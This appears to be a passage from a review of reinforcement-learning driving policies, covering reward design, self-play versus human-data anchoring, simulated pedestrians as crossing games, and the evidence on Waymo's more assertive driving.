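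The training simulation includes some deliberately bad drivers. Up to 5% of road users occasionally can't see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. A fifth of training runs have no working traffic lights. The stated aim is to produce a defensive driver that doesn't need others to cooperate.

The table lists the reward terms, the range from which the simulator draws each weight, and the setting for the safety-first test described below.

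| Term | Effect on the reward | Weight in training | Safety-first weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 for each waypoint and for the destination | fixed | fixed |
| Collision | −(weight + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Leaving the road | −weight | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Comfort | −weight for exceeding 3 m/s² forwards or sideways, or 5 m/s³ of jerk | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Red light | −weight for crossing the stop line | 0 to 1 | 1 |
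| Lane direction | small penalty for facing the wrong way | 0.00025 to 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Lane position | small penalty for straying from a preferred line | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.0038 |
| Reversing | small penalty while moving backwards | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.005 |
| Moving along the lane | small bonus above 2.5 m/s | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Time | tiny penalty, except while stationary | 0.000025 | 0.000025 |

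In a collision at 10 m/s, the most reckless driver loses 1 point, the same amount it gains for reaching a waypoint, and the most careful driver loses 4. At walking pace, the penalty ranges from about 0.1 points for the most reckless driver to 3.1 for the most careful, so reckless drivers have little reason to avoid a slow bump.

None of these terms rewards leaving room, so any margin the cars keep must come from simulator noise and the unpredictability of other road users.

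GIGAFLOW also gives far more weight to distant rewards. Its discount factor is 0.999 per 0.3-second step, so a reward loses half its value when delayed by about three and a half minutes, compared with 6.9 seconds in the 2026 study. Even so, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues capped red lights at 10 seconds in training, because longer waits would have created an incentive for law-abiding cars to run them.

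### Benchmark scores and 17.5 years without an incident

One GIGAFLOW policy, with no further training, beat the best specialised systems of the time on three benchmarks. It averaged 94.7 out of 100 on three sets of CARLA routes and scored 93.8 on nuPlan, compared with 88.3 and 92.2 for the previous best systems. On Waymo scenes with IDM traffic, it scored 99.2 by a formula that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised, and the best earlier system could have scored at most 94.3. Across 44,097 of those scenes, it had 187 collisions. The researchers reviewed each collision and judged that the policy could have avoided five.

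These benchmarks mostly reward safe progress, so their scores are of little use for judging style. nuPlan's score does not take red lights into account. Two of the Waymo figures are more informative. GIGAFLOW drove 6.8% farther than the human drivers did in the same scenes, and it was 5.87 metres from the human's position on average. In the 2026 study, the equivalent distance was 14.07 metres for self-play without an anchor and 5.93 metres with one. The comparison is rough because the tests used different traffic and destinations, but GIGAFLOW's figure is much closer to the anchored policy's than to the unanchored one's.

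GIGAFLOW got 0.62 on the 2023 version of Waymo's realism score. A copy of the recordings got 0.722 and cars that never move got 0.50, so GIGAFLOW was a little over halfway between the two. It beat several models trained on human data. The result is slightly weaker than it appears because a scripted controller moved the pedestrians, and adding a small amount of random noise to every position had raised the score by two points. The score is not comparable with SPACeR's 0.741, which comes from the 2024 version.

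The most quoted figure is 17.5 simulated years, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. For this test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave every driver the safety-first weights. They also turned off the noise in the cars' response to the controls and had the policy choose actions 15 times a second instead of about three. Each car perceived the others as 10 centimetres larger on every side, which added some clearance that the reward doesn't provide.

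They compare the result with American drivers, who average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But each simulated car shared the road with 49 careful copies of itself. The test shows that such a policy can drive for a very long time without making a mistake of its own, but not how often it would crash among people.

### Style as a setting

Because the network takes its reward weights as an input, an operator can change its driving style after training by entering different values. A lower red-light weight makes the network more likely to run red lights, and a comfort weight near zero makes it corner harder.

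Cusumano-Towner and colleagues simulated driving through nuPlan scenes with 200 random combinations of settings and grouped the resulting paths to see which settings matter most. The preferred position within the lane explained the most variation, followed by how close the car had to come to its goal. Comfort came fourth. The collision weight wasn't among the top six, although it is the setting a designer would most naturally use to make a car more cautious. In ordinary scenes, even a driver with a low collision weight has little reason to come near anyone, so the weight may matter only when traffic is tight.

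The settings are also hard to interpret. A collision weight of 3 doesn't correspond to a specific headway or gap, so someone has to measure how each combination of settings affects driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest choosing the combination that best matches the driving of an ideal recorded driver. This would use human data to select a style the network already has, which takes much less data than teaching the network to drive.

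### TerraZero

In July 2026, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues took the approach without human data further in *TerraZero*. Their team at Applied Intuition overlaps with that of Chang and colleagues, who developed SPACeR there. TerraZero uses real street maps from the Waymo and nuPlan datasets but none of the recorded driving. Its reward is based on GIGAFLOW's and also uses random weights.

The main addition to the training scenes is a set of scripted road users and obstacles: parked vehicles, crashed cars, roadworks, jaywalkers, and Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) cars that switch between default, assertive and cautious modes. The policy doesn't control any of them, so it can't develop a private convention with them. The simulator also hides the destination from 30% of the cars, which must then drive sensibly along the road.

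On SPACeR's own test, TerraZero's cars scored almost the same for realism as SPACeR's (0.740 and 0.741). TerraZero's cars collided less often, in 0.6% of cases compared with 3.6% for SPACeR's, but strayed further from the recorded paths (6.1 metres compared with 4.1). On the 2023 score, TerraZero, which also controlled the pedestrians, got 0.632 and GIGAFLOW got 0.619.

SPACeR still scored clearly higher for pedestrians and cyclists, at 0.729 against 0.688. The largest difference was in how well they kept to the map. Human data is probably hardest to replace here, because most of the hand-written terms concern lanes, which matter little to pedestrians.

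The comparison is uneven because TerraZero trained on 32 graphics cards with nearly half a million maps, while SPACeR trained on one card with 10,000 scenes. The near-tie for cars shows that a varied simulator and a detailed reward can match an anchor on this score, but not that they need fewer resources or that adding an anchor wouldn't help.

As a planner for a single car, TerraZero scored 94.2 on nuPlan, slightly above GIGAFLOW. On InterPlan, a set of unusual scenes such as accident sites and jaywalking, it scored 70.9, compared with 63.7 for the next best system. In a larger set of InterPlan scenes, it avoided at-fault collisions 95.5% of the time but scored only 67.1 out of 100 for progress, so in unusual situations it is more likely to get held up than to hit something. Wu and colleagues chose the style settings separately for each benchmark, so the same network may have driven in different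 styles on nuPlan and InterPlan.

### Is self-play alien by nature?

One view is that self-play will always drift away from human driving unless human data holds it back. The argument from conventions supports this, since more practice among copies only makes a policy better at working with copies. Cornelisse and colleagues also found supporting evidence. Without the human-data anchor, the policy's choices kept diverging from the anchor's throughout training, even though the policy trained with the anchor became about as good at reaching its destination safely.

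The other view is that self-play driving looks unlike human driving when the reward is very simple. Cornelisse and colleagues deliberately used almost the simplest reward possible so that the effect of the human data would be easy to see. This suited their purpose, but it makes their unanchored policy a poor representative of self-play in general. GIGAFLOW and TerraZero use detailed rewards and varied partners, and they come close to anchored policies on several measures without training on human driving data.

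In the 2026 study itself, training on a wider variety of maps also reduced at-fault collisions more than adding the anchor did. In the 200 hard scenes with replayed traffic, unanchored cars trained on only 10 maps had an at-fault collision rate of 46.2%. With 10,000 maps the rate was 4.1%, and adding an anchor from 30 minutes of driving reduced it to 2.4%.

For cars in ordinary traffic, the second view fits the evidence better. But the policies trained without human drives still use human knowledge. TerraZero learned to drive on the left where people do, without being told to, because the map records each lane's direction and the reward penalises driving against it. Cornelisse and colleagues instead relied on the anchor to supply this convention.

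The difference matters for unwritten conventions. A designer can easily specify the direction of a lane, but much less easily how long a driver should hesitate before taking a turn at a four-way stop, or how a pedestrian drifts towards the kerb before crossing. Recordings contain such habits whether or not anyone has noticed them, which may be why SPACeR still leads for pedestrians and cyclists.

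Cars trained without human data also don't choose their speed as people do, even though detailed rewards removed much of their strange driving. On the 2023 realism score, GIGAFLOW's likelihood for speed was 0.26 and TerraZero's was 0.27, while the better imitation models got 0.43 to 0.48 and a copy of the recordings got 0.56.

The most useful missing experiment would compare bare and detailed rewards, each with and without a human anchor, in the same simulator. Every existing comparison between a human anchor and a detailed reward also changes the maps, the amount of training or the discount factor.

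None of these tests used live human partners. A person who meets a pushy car might give way the first time and refuse the second, and the scores above would not capture either response. Cornelisse and colleagues say it remains an open question how far their results carry over to real roads, and the same is true of the other studies. The evidence so far supports the claim that anchored and richly trained policies drive more like recorded people than policies trained by self-play alone, but whether people find them easier to share a road with is still untested.

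## Learned drivers and simulated pedestrians

Drivers and pedestrians react to each other at a crosswalk. People tend to step out when a car slows and stay on the kerb when it speeds up. A driving policy therefore learns whatever works with the pedestrians in its simulator. It can push through without penalty if they always give way, but has to wait if they never look. Pedestrians are also harder than cars to simulate realistically without human data, as SPACeR's results showed.

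### A crossing as a game

Suppose a car and a pedestrian reach a crosswalk together, and each has to go or wait without knowing what the other will do. Whoever waits loses 3 seconds. If both go, they collide, which counts as a loss of 300 seconds for the car and 1,000 for the pedestrian. These numbers are invented. Each cell of the table gives the car's payoff first and the pedestrian's second.

| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian waits |
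|---|---|---|
| Car goes | −300, −1,000 | 0, −3 |
| Car waits | −3, 0 | −3, −3 |

This is a version of the game of chicken. It has two stable outcomes: either the car goes first or the pedestrian does, and neither can do better by changing only its own choice. Which outcome occurs can't be determined from the payoffs alone, so it depends on law, custom or reputation.

If pedestrians go with probability p, the car loses an average of 300p in reward by going and 3 by waiting, so it should go whenever p is below 1%. The same reward function can therefore produce opposite driving styles, because a policy will learn to go every time if the pedestrians in training always wait, and to wait every time if they always go.

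The pedestrian's calculation is similar, but the threshold is stricter. Going is worthwhile only if the chance that the car goes is below 0.3%.

Adam Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) uses game theory to predict how self-driving cars will affect cities. Pedestrians hesitate in front of human drivers partly because a driver might not stop. If everyone knows that self-driving cars avoid risk and will always yield, people can cross whenever they like. In the table, the pedestrian then always crosses and the car loses 3 seconds each time. Millard-Ball expected this to favour walkable neighbourhoods but also to make self-driving cars slow and less attractive to buy.

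The argument depends on pedestrians being almost certain that the car will stop. With the payoffs above, believing there is a 0.3% chance that it won't is enough to keep them on the kerb, and they might reasonably doubt whether the car has seen them or is driving itself. Even a car that always tries to yield needs about 7 metres to stop from 10 m/s on a dry road, so it can't stop in time for anyone who steps out closer than that.

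*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models a car and a pedestrian that choose repeatedly as they approach each other. If position is the only signal of intent, the best strategies for both must include some chance of a collision. The single-round game above has a similar solution, in which the car goes 0.3% of the time and the pedestrian 1%. They collide in 3 of every 100,000 encounters and both wait in almost 99%. No manufacturer could openly adopt such a strategy, so cars need other ways to signal that they intend to go. Only encounters with real robotaxis can show how far people will exploit a car that yields.

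### Recorded and scripted pedestrians

A recorded pedestrian can't react to the learning car. One who waited in the recording will wait even if the car stops, so the car gains nothing by stopping. Training on recordings therefore rewards assertive driving towards people who waited, and people who walked are just moving obstacles that the car may pass however closely.

Recorded pedestrians also make some collisions unavoidable. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found four on nuPlan in which pedestrians walked into GIGAFLOW's car, where a real person would have walked around it. In tests, these collisions make the policy look slightly worse than it is. They would do more harm in training, because a policy penalised for them would learn not to stop near people. It could avoid the penalty only by staying far from anyone who might walk its way, which is more caution than real pedestrians require.

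Scripted pedestrians, which follow rules, can be just as unrealistic. When Wang and colleagues at Aalto University tested CARLA's default pedestrian, the AI walker, in traffic that didn't yield to pedestrians, vehicles hit it in 23.3% of 2,000 attempted crossings. A driver trained among such pedestrians should learn to expect anyone at the kerb to step out. Some testers go further and build "suicidal" pedestrians to create dangerous situations. These are useful for finding weaknesses in a finished system, but a policy trained only among them would probably be timid around ordinary pedestrians.

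### Social forces and selfish cars

The social force model, which Helbing and Molnár introduced for crowds in 1995, treats a pedestrian as a particle pulled toward a destination and pushed away from obstacles and other people. Unlike a replayed recording of a real pedestrian, this simulated pedestrian reacts to the car, so a driving policy can learn to control the pedestrian's movements.

Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, added a measure of how willing the pedestrian is to cross. At each step, this willingness moves part of the way towards

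1 / (1 + e^−(3.0·t − 0.3·a − 2.2))

where t is the pedestrian's spare time in seconds (the time until the car arrives, minus the time they need to react and cross the lane) and a is the car's acceleration in m/s². The pedestrian heads for the far side only while their willingness is above 0.3.

Suppose the car is 20 metres away at 10 m/s, and the pedestrian needs 1.55 seconds to react and cross a 3-metre lane, which leaves 0.45 seconds to spare. If the car holds its speed, the formula gives 0.30, which is right at the threshold. If the car brakes at the simulator's limit of 0.3 g (2.9 m/s²), the formula gives 0.51 and the pedestrian will tend to set off. If it accelerates equally hard, the formula gives 0.15 and the pedestrian will tend to stay. Another force pushes pedestrians sideways out of the path of an approaching car, and it reaches further ahead when the car is faster. A driver whose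 only goal is to make progress along the road therefore has good reason to accelerate towards pedestrians.

To counter this, Crosato and colleagues borrowed social value orientation from psychology. It is an angle, φ, that describes how much weight a person gives to other people's welfare relative to their own:

reward = cos φ · (car's reward) + sin φ · (pedestrian's reward)

The car is entirely selfish at φ = 0° and entirely altruistic at 90°. Its own reward is +40 for reaching the end of the road and −100 for a collision, plus a term that encourages speed. The pedestrian's reward is proportional to their walking speed towards the far kerb. It counts only while they want to cross and are ahead of the car, and it shrinks as the car approaches.

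The policies trained only with the new, fairly cautious pedestrian all drove aggressively at first, even with φ close to 90°. The pedestrian seldom crossed in front of a moving car, so the policies never learned that braking could earn the altruistic part of the reward. Crosato and colleagues fixed this by using a reckless pedestrian, who always crosses, for the first half of training. The policies learned to brake for that pedestrian and then also braked for the cautious one. This is some of the clearest evidence that the training partner can affect driving style as much as the reward does.

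They then trained ten policies, one with PPO and one with SAC at each φ of 0°, 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°. In their example encounters, the 0° car speeds up and goes first, and the pedestrian crosses behind it. The 40° and 80° cars yield, and the 80° car slows early so that the pedestrian can set off. Across 1,000 test runs, the average minimum distance between car and pedestrian increased with φ. This distance was larger with SAC, whose cars stopped much earlier to yield, but PPO's cars accelerated and braked more smoothly.

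Crosato and colleagues say that they achieved this range of styles "without affecting pedestrian safety". Their evidence is that no policy hit anyone in those 1,000 runs or in another 1,000 with pedestrians who ignored the car. But with no collisions in 1,000 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a car that met ten such pedestrians a day would hit one about every month. The runs also can't have included any inattentive pedestrian who stepped out too close for the car to avoid, even though a car limited to 0.3 g needs 17 metres to stop from 10 m/s. The cars also knew every position exactly. The selfish cars passed closer to people, so they would have had less room for error if their sensors or brakes had been worse. The experiment shows that selfish cars can avoid collisions under ideal conditions, but φ could still affect safety.

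The formula also shrinks the collision penalty as the car becomes more altruistic, because the penalty is part of the car's own reward. It falls from 100 at φ = 0° to about 17 at 80°, and would be zero at 90°. Being hit doesn't directly reduce the pedestrian's reward, which depends only on their progress and the car's distance. A safer design would keep the collision penalty outside the trade-off between the two rewards.

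The selfish car stopped for pedestrians who ignored it and pushed past those who would give way. Crosato and colleagues describe this as distinguishing exploitable from hazardous behaviour. The car partly avoids Millard-Ball's problem because it doesn't yield to everyone. But it treats attentive pedestrians worst, which rewards people for looking at their phones or pretending to.

### Pedestrians with human limits

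Newer models also train pedestrians by reinforcement learning, but give them imperfect eyesight and bodies that take time to move. In the one that Wang and colleagues at Aalto tested against the AI walker, the pedestrian sees only the two nearest approaching cars in each lane, within 70 metres, and misjudges their distances. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses to stop, walk at 1.2 m/s, run at 3 m/s or step back at 2 m/s, and its body takes about a third of a second to respond. Its reward is +40 for reaching the other side and −120 for being hit, with small penalties for delay, near misses, running and stepping back.

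After training in CARLA, this pedestrian reproduced ten findings from research on how people cross:

- It hesitates more in dense traffic.
- It accepts a gap it had refused once it has waited long enough.
- It accepts a gap more often when the car will take longer to arrive.
- For the same time to arrival, it accepts a gap more often when the car is faster.
- It sets off sooner when a yielding car approaches slowly.
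- It sets off sooner when a yielding car stops further away.
- It sometimes starts to cross and then retreats.
- It runs or steps back when in danger.
- It crosses several lanes in one go when traffic is light.
- It crosses lane by lane when traffic is dense.

The last two findings are the same, since any crossing not made in one go counts as lane by lane. The evidence that it runs more in dense traffic is also weak. Most of the comparisons check only whether the behaviour changes in the right direction, not whether the amounts match.

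Vehicles hit this pedestrian in 7.5% of crossings, about a third of the AI walker's rate but far above the rate for real people. The study doesn't train a driver against this pedestrian, so the effect on driving style is unknown. Such training could reward a car for slowing early, because the pedestrian sets off sooner when the car stops 8 metres away instead of 4, and the car can then move on sooner. But the pedestrian also hesitates and retreats, so a car can make it back off by acting as if it won't stop.

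The Aalto team also continued the training in lighter, slower traffic where drivers yielded much more often. The pedestrian then walked more, and less often hesitated, turned back, ran or stepped back. This is roughly what Millard-Ball predicted, although the lighter, slower traffic may have caused some of the change.

Wang and colleagues at Leeds trained a simulated pedestrian and driver together. Each gets 40 points for getting past the crossing, minus half a point per time unit of delay, and loses 40 for a collision. The driver also loses 30 for entering the crossing zone without yielding to a nearby pedestrian. The researchers tested four versions, with limits on vision, movement, both or neither.

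The limit on vision is an error in the angle at which the driver and pedestrian see each other, which matters much more at a distance. With an angular error of 0.05 radians, which is within the range tested, a driver whose eyes are 1.2 metres above the road misjudges a distance of 5 metres by about 0.9 metres and one of 20 metres by about 9 metres. Repeated looks reduce the error. The limits on movement are that the pedestrian must spend effort to change speed and can do so only between steps, and that the car's acceleration follows the driver's intention gradually.

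The researchers compared the results with 34 encounters recorded at a zebra crossing in Leeds. In the table, a lower mismatch score means that speeds, distances and timing were closer to the recordings.

| Version | Mismatch score | Average displacement | Who went first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 3.57 | 5.17 m | always the pedestrian |
| Limits on vision | 3.28 | 4.60 m | always the pedestrian |
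| Limits on movement | 3.19 | 5.61 m | sometimes the car |
| Both limits | 2.42 | 2.87 m | sometimes the car |
| Behaviour clone | 3.92 | 5.92 m | sometimes the car |

Without limits on movement, the pedestrian could dash across before the car arrived, so the driver had no need to yield and hardly slowed down. Adding the limits changed the driver's behaviour as well as the pedestrian's, because a pedestrian who can't sprint freely has to negotiate with the driver. Each version changes several things at once, including the driver's controls, so the study can't show how much of the change in the driver's behaviour came from the pedestrian.

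Accurate simulated pedestrians wouldn't remove the incentive to drive assertively, because real people give way to fast cars. Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, first trained models of drivers and pedestrians on 336 recorded near misses, then refined them by reinforcement learning in CARLA. They used the resulting models to generate 198,157 encounters, which people could not tell from real ones in a Turing test. The simulated pedestrians yielded more often when the car was closer or faster, as real pedestrians do. A driving policy rewarded only for progress and for avoiding collisions could exploit this, because nothing in its reward would discourage it from hurrying pedestrians.

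### A car and twelve pedestrians

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026) trained a car together with 12 pedestrians on a small map with two junctions. The pedestrians follow computed routes, but a learned policy decides when each one goes or waits. Each also has a hidden tendency to jaywalk. When a pedestrian decides to go, the chance that they cross away from the crosswalk ranges from 0 to 25%, depending on that tendency.

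The researchers also trained a second car with scripted pedestrians who never wait. They tested both cars with both kinds of pedestrian, for 500 runs each.

| Car trained with | Tested with | Reached goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted pedestrians | Scripted pedestrians | 65% | 20% |
| Scripted pedestrians | Learned pedestrians | 65% | 16% |
| Learned pedestrians | Scripted pedestrians | 76% | 16% |
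| Learned pedestrians | Learned pedestrians | 78% | 14% |

Testing each car with both scripted and learned pedestrians separates the effect of the car's training from the effect of the pedestrians' behavior. With scripted pedestrians, training the car with learned ones cut its collision rate from 20% to 16%. For the car trained without learned pedestrians, replacing the scripted pedestrians with learned ones in the test produced the same drop. Making both changes lowered the rate to 14%, so more careful pedestrians contributed about as much as better driving. With 500 runs per test, each rate has a standard error of nearly two percentage points, so the four-point differences are only suggestive. The improvement in reaching the goal is clearer, and nearly all of it came from the car.

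The pedestrians' waiting was partly rewarded, although Aryan and colleagues describe it as emergent. Pedestrians received a bonus of 0.3 for waiting near a car that was approaching fast, while the car got no reward for stopping. The designers chose this to keep the car from yielding forever, but in the crossing game it pushes both sides towards letting the car go first. Some of the lower collision rate may therefore depend on pedestrians accepting a lower priority, which real people haven't agreed to.

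The car's speed supports this concern. When the nearest pedestrian was within 3 metres, the car averaged 5.43 m/s near people using a crosswalk and 8.08 m/s near jaywalkers, close to its top speed of 8.33 m/s. The researchers attribute the difference to surprise, since the car can't observe who is likely to jaywalk. Location could explain some of the gap, because jaywalkers cross between junctions, where cars drive faster anyway. The reward also penalised speeding near occupied crosswalks, although it had a similar penalty near jaywalkers.

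Jaywalking made up 13% of crossings but 62% of collisions, so a jaywalker's crossing was about 11 times as likely to end in a collision as a crossing at a crosswalk. When Aryan and colleagues removed jaywalkers, the share of runs with a collision fell only from 16% to 15%. When half of all crossings were jaywalking, it rose to 28%. A run ends at the first collision, so some cars that no longer hit a jaywalker may have gone on to hit someone else, which could partly explain the small drop. But the car still hit someone in 15% of runs without jaywalkers, so being surprised by them cannot be its only problem.

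### Learned drivers and people compared

There is little evidence on whether learned drivers are more assertive around pedestrians than human drivers, and the findings are mixed. Most of the experiments above compare one policy with another. The two main direct comparisons with human drivers both use small sets of recordings.

In a doctoral thesis from Glasgow, *Social-aware autonomous vehicle-pedestrian coupled decision-making and behavior planning*, Dang (2026) trained cars to drive through a shared space with three pedestrians. The pedestrians followed a social force model that also accounted for their uncertainty about what others would do. The table compares four learned cars with human drivers recorded in the same kind of scene. Peak acceleration includes braking.

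| Driver | Collided | Average speed | Average jerk | Average peak acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dang's full model | 6% | 4.47 m/s | 0.52 m/s³ | 1.62 m/s² |
| Same, without modelling risk | 11% | 4.04 m/s | 0.54 m/s³ | 1.66 m/s² |
| Standard SAC | 22% | 4.31 m/s | 0.45 m/s³ | 1.56 m/s² |
| Earlier PPO method | 17% | 4.14 m/s | 1.25 m/s³ | 3.74 m/s² |
| Human drivers | 0% | 2.92 m/s | 0.61 m/s³ | 4.24 m/s² |

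All four learned cars drove 38% to 53% faster than the human drivers, and three also drove more smoothly. In one scene, the human driver slowed almost to a standstill for a pedestrian who had stopped to let the car through, and took 27 seconds to get past everyone. Dang's full model slowed only to about 3 m/s, passed behind two pedestrians and finished in about half the time. In another scene, both the human driver and the model braked early and hard, to around 2 m/s. Dang attributes the learned cars' higher speeds to the reward, which favors moving whenever there is no threat of a collision.

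The speeds and the first scene suggest that the learned cars were more assertive than people, but the table doesn't include clearances, so it can't show whether they were aggressive. Smoothness is a poor guide to safety here, since the car with the least jerk had the most collisions. Dang thinks this car held its speed even when close to pedestrians.

All the published collision rates match multiples of one eighteenth, after rounding, which suggests there were only 18 test scenes. If so, the full model's 6% collision rate represents a single collision. The comparison with human drivers is also uneven, because they met the real pedestrians, while the learned cars met simulated ones who could react differently.

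The Leeds study's results are more mixed. When its simulated driver with limits on movement but perfect vision went first, it passed the crossing earlier and faster than the human drivers. When it yielded, it braked further from the crossing and more abruptly than they did. The study suggests that it was too confident in its predictions of the pedestrian. A version that also had imperfect vision braked more gently, although still slightly early. It drove more slowly overall than the human drivers and usually yielded in encounters where the real car had gone first. When it did go first, it drove as aggressively as the version with perfect vision.

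The most realistic Leeds driver was therefore less assertive than people in deciding who went first. Its reward helps explain this, because the penalty for failing to yield was 30 points, nearly as large as the penalty for a collision. Harsh braking wasn't penalized, which may be why the driver with perfect vision braked abruptly. Dang's cars and the Leeds driver differ in their rewards, pedestrians and roads, so their opposite results don't show a general tendency of reinforcement learning.

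Dang also ran a virtual reality experiment with one person in a driving simulator and another walking in a motion-capture suit. When the pedestrian's intention was unclear, most drivers slowed only slightly, and more than half didn't slow at all if they had plenty of time. When the pedestrian clearly meant to cross, many braked moderately or hard, especially when there was little time. An automated car was also tested in simulation with simulated pedestrians, using a planner based on game theory rather than a policy trained by reinforcement learning. It averaged 9.60 m/s, compared with 9.47 m/s for the human drivers, and its peak acceleration was 0.36 m/s² lower. Researchers could use the same equipment to test a learned policy and a human driver with the same live pedestrian, which would be a much fairer comparison of who brakes earlier and who leaves more room.

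## Whether more assertive robotaxis are safer

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was long known for cars that waited for everyone. During 2025, people in San Francisco noticed its cars driving more assertively. Waymo describes this as a deliberate choice and has not shown that reinforcement learning caused it, so the change doesn't confirm that the incentives found in simulators shape real cars. But it raises the question of whether assertive driving is safer.

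### What people noticed

In June 2025, Waymo's cars were rolling forward at crosswalks once a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing, according to the local news site SFist, which drew on *San Francisco Chronicle* reporting. William Riggs, an engineering professor who had been documenting the cars, saw "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness".

Bindley (2025) collected further examples in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. One car at a four-way stop set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Police saw another make an illegal U-turn. A third began to accelerate while Marc Schreiber was still on a crosswalk, as soon as he had passed its front. This caught him off guard, and he concluded that the company had made its cars more aggressive.

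By the definitions used here, the car at the four-way stop was assertive. The car Schreiber encountered wasn't assertive towards him, because it let him go first, but it waited only briefly after he had passed. Whether that was aggressive depends on how long human drivers wait, and SFist describes the rolling start as something most human drivers do. A frequent rider told Bindley that the cars now get closer to other vehicles than a human driver would, which would be aggressive if measurements confirmed it. The U-turn was illegal. These are all anecdotes, without measurements of gaps or waiting times from before and after the change.

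### The argument from predictability

David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, said in June 2025 that an assertive driver is "more predictable" and does what people expect of other humans on the road. Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco* quotes him as saying that Waymo had expected a trade-off between obeying every traffic law and getting passengers to their destinations in reasonable time, but found none. Margines also said Waymo had data showing that driving more like humans made the cars safer. SFist said it had not seen those data.

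In December, Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said overly passive cars become disruptive, and that Waymo needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco.

Together, their remarks suggest this argument:

1. Other road users expect cars to drive as people do.
2. A car that is much more cautious than people breaks those expectations and blocks traffic.
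3. Surprise and delay lead to conflicts, such as rear-end crashes.
4. A more assertive car, closer to human driving, therefore causes fewer conflicts.

The conclusion also requires that going first more often prevents more conflicts than it creates. Ludwick's point about disruption doesn't depend on this, because a car that blocks a street disrupts traffic even if nobody crashes.

### What people expect of a Waymo

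It is reasonable to expect an unfamiliar car to drive like a human, but Waymo's cars are easy to recognise, and San Franciscans had years to learn that they wait. Schreiber was surprised because the car no longer behaved like the Waymos he knew. Drivers also accept smaller gaps when cutting in ahead of Waymo's cars, which may be another sign that people treat them differently.

Making robotaxis drive more like humans can make them less predictable for a while to people who are used to them, even if it helps people who are encountering the cars for the first time. Software updates make this worse because they can change a whole fleet's driving within days.

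### Whether caution causes rear-end crashes

If cautious cars surprise the drivers behind them, those drivers should rear-end them unusually often. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), is the best independent test of this. It compared driverless Waymos with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024, before people reported the change in driving style. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read every crash description and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

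In crashes between two vehicles over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles ran into them from behind 13 times, a rate 40% below the human one. The 95% confidence interval for the 40% figure runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so the cautious cars were probably hit from behind less often than human drivers, and almost certainly not much more often.

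This counts against the idea that caution had made Waymo's cars unusually likely to be hit, though it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. A careful car can almost always avoid hitting the vehicle ahead but has much less control over the driver behind, so we should expect part of the difference between 91% and 40%. Slowing in a more familiar way might still have prevented some of the 13 crashes.

In a Phoenix crash described in Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, a Waymo braked suddenly for a cat, and several cars ran into the Waymo and each other. The problem was the abrupt braking. A car that goes first more often at junctions would have had to brake just as hard, but one that noticed the cat earlier could have stopped more gently.

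Focal News' *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (2026) found that the other driver fled in 43 of 88 crashes. Experts suggested that sudden braking and confusion might contribute, which Waymo disputes. But drivers decide to flee after a crash, so their fleeing is weak evidence of what caused it.

The case for assertiveness is stronger when traffic is blocked. One of Bindley's interviewees was once stuck in a Waymo for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. Ludwick says the cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a person would. This helps traffic move, but it takes the car into the oncoming lane, so it's safer only if the car judges the gap well.

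### Predictable without being assertive

A cautious car can be predictable, meaning that other people can tell what it will do next. School buses in most US states stop at railway crossings even when no train is coming, and drivers behind them learn to expect it. A car that slows early at a crosswalk shows pedestrians that it will yield.

A car that is assertive only some of the time can be harder to predict. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, reports that *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded Waymos driving on more than a dozen times as he tried to cross at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Fowler took one step off the kerb, then paused to see whether the car would stop. Waymo said that its cars look for signs of intent, such as forward motion,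 and might not stop if cars beside them don't yield.

Fowler was waiting for a sign that the car would stop, while the car may have predicted from his pause that he wasn't going to cross. In the crossing game, the car then goes first. Fowler argued that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk. A car that always did so would be more cautious and easier to predict, although it would sometimes stop for people who were only standing around.

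His test took place in 2024, before people reported the change, so Waymo's older style was not cautious in every situation. This makes a simple comparison between timid old cars and assertive new ones doubtful.

Assertiveness helps when road users take turns. If a car at a four-way stop keeps waiting when its turn comes, the others can't tell when it will go. Going when its turn comes is both assertive and predictable. The car in Bindley's account took someone else's turn. Human drivers may do this too, but nobody at the junction can plan for it.

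### Human habits that break the law

Designers who want a car to do what people expect have to decide which human habits it should copy. Bindley heard a second-hand account of a Waymo rolling through a stop sign, as many Californians do, though the company says it designs its cars to stop completely. One resident admitted that she rolls through stop signs herself but didn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge when it was safe to do so.

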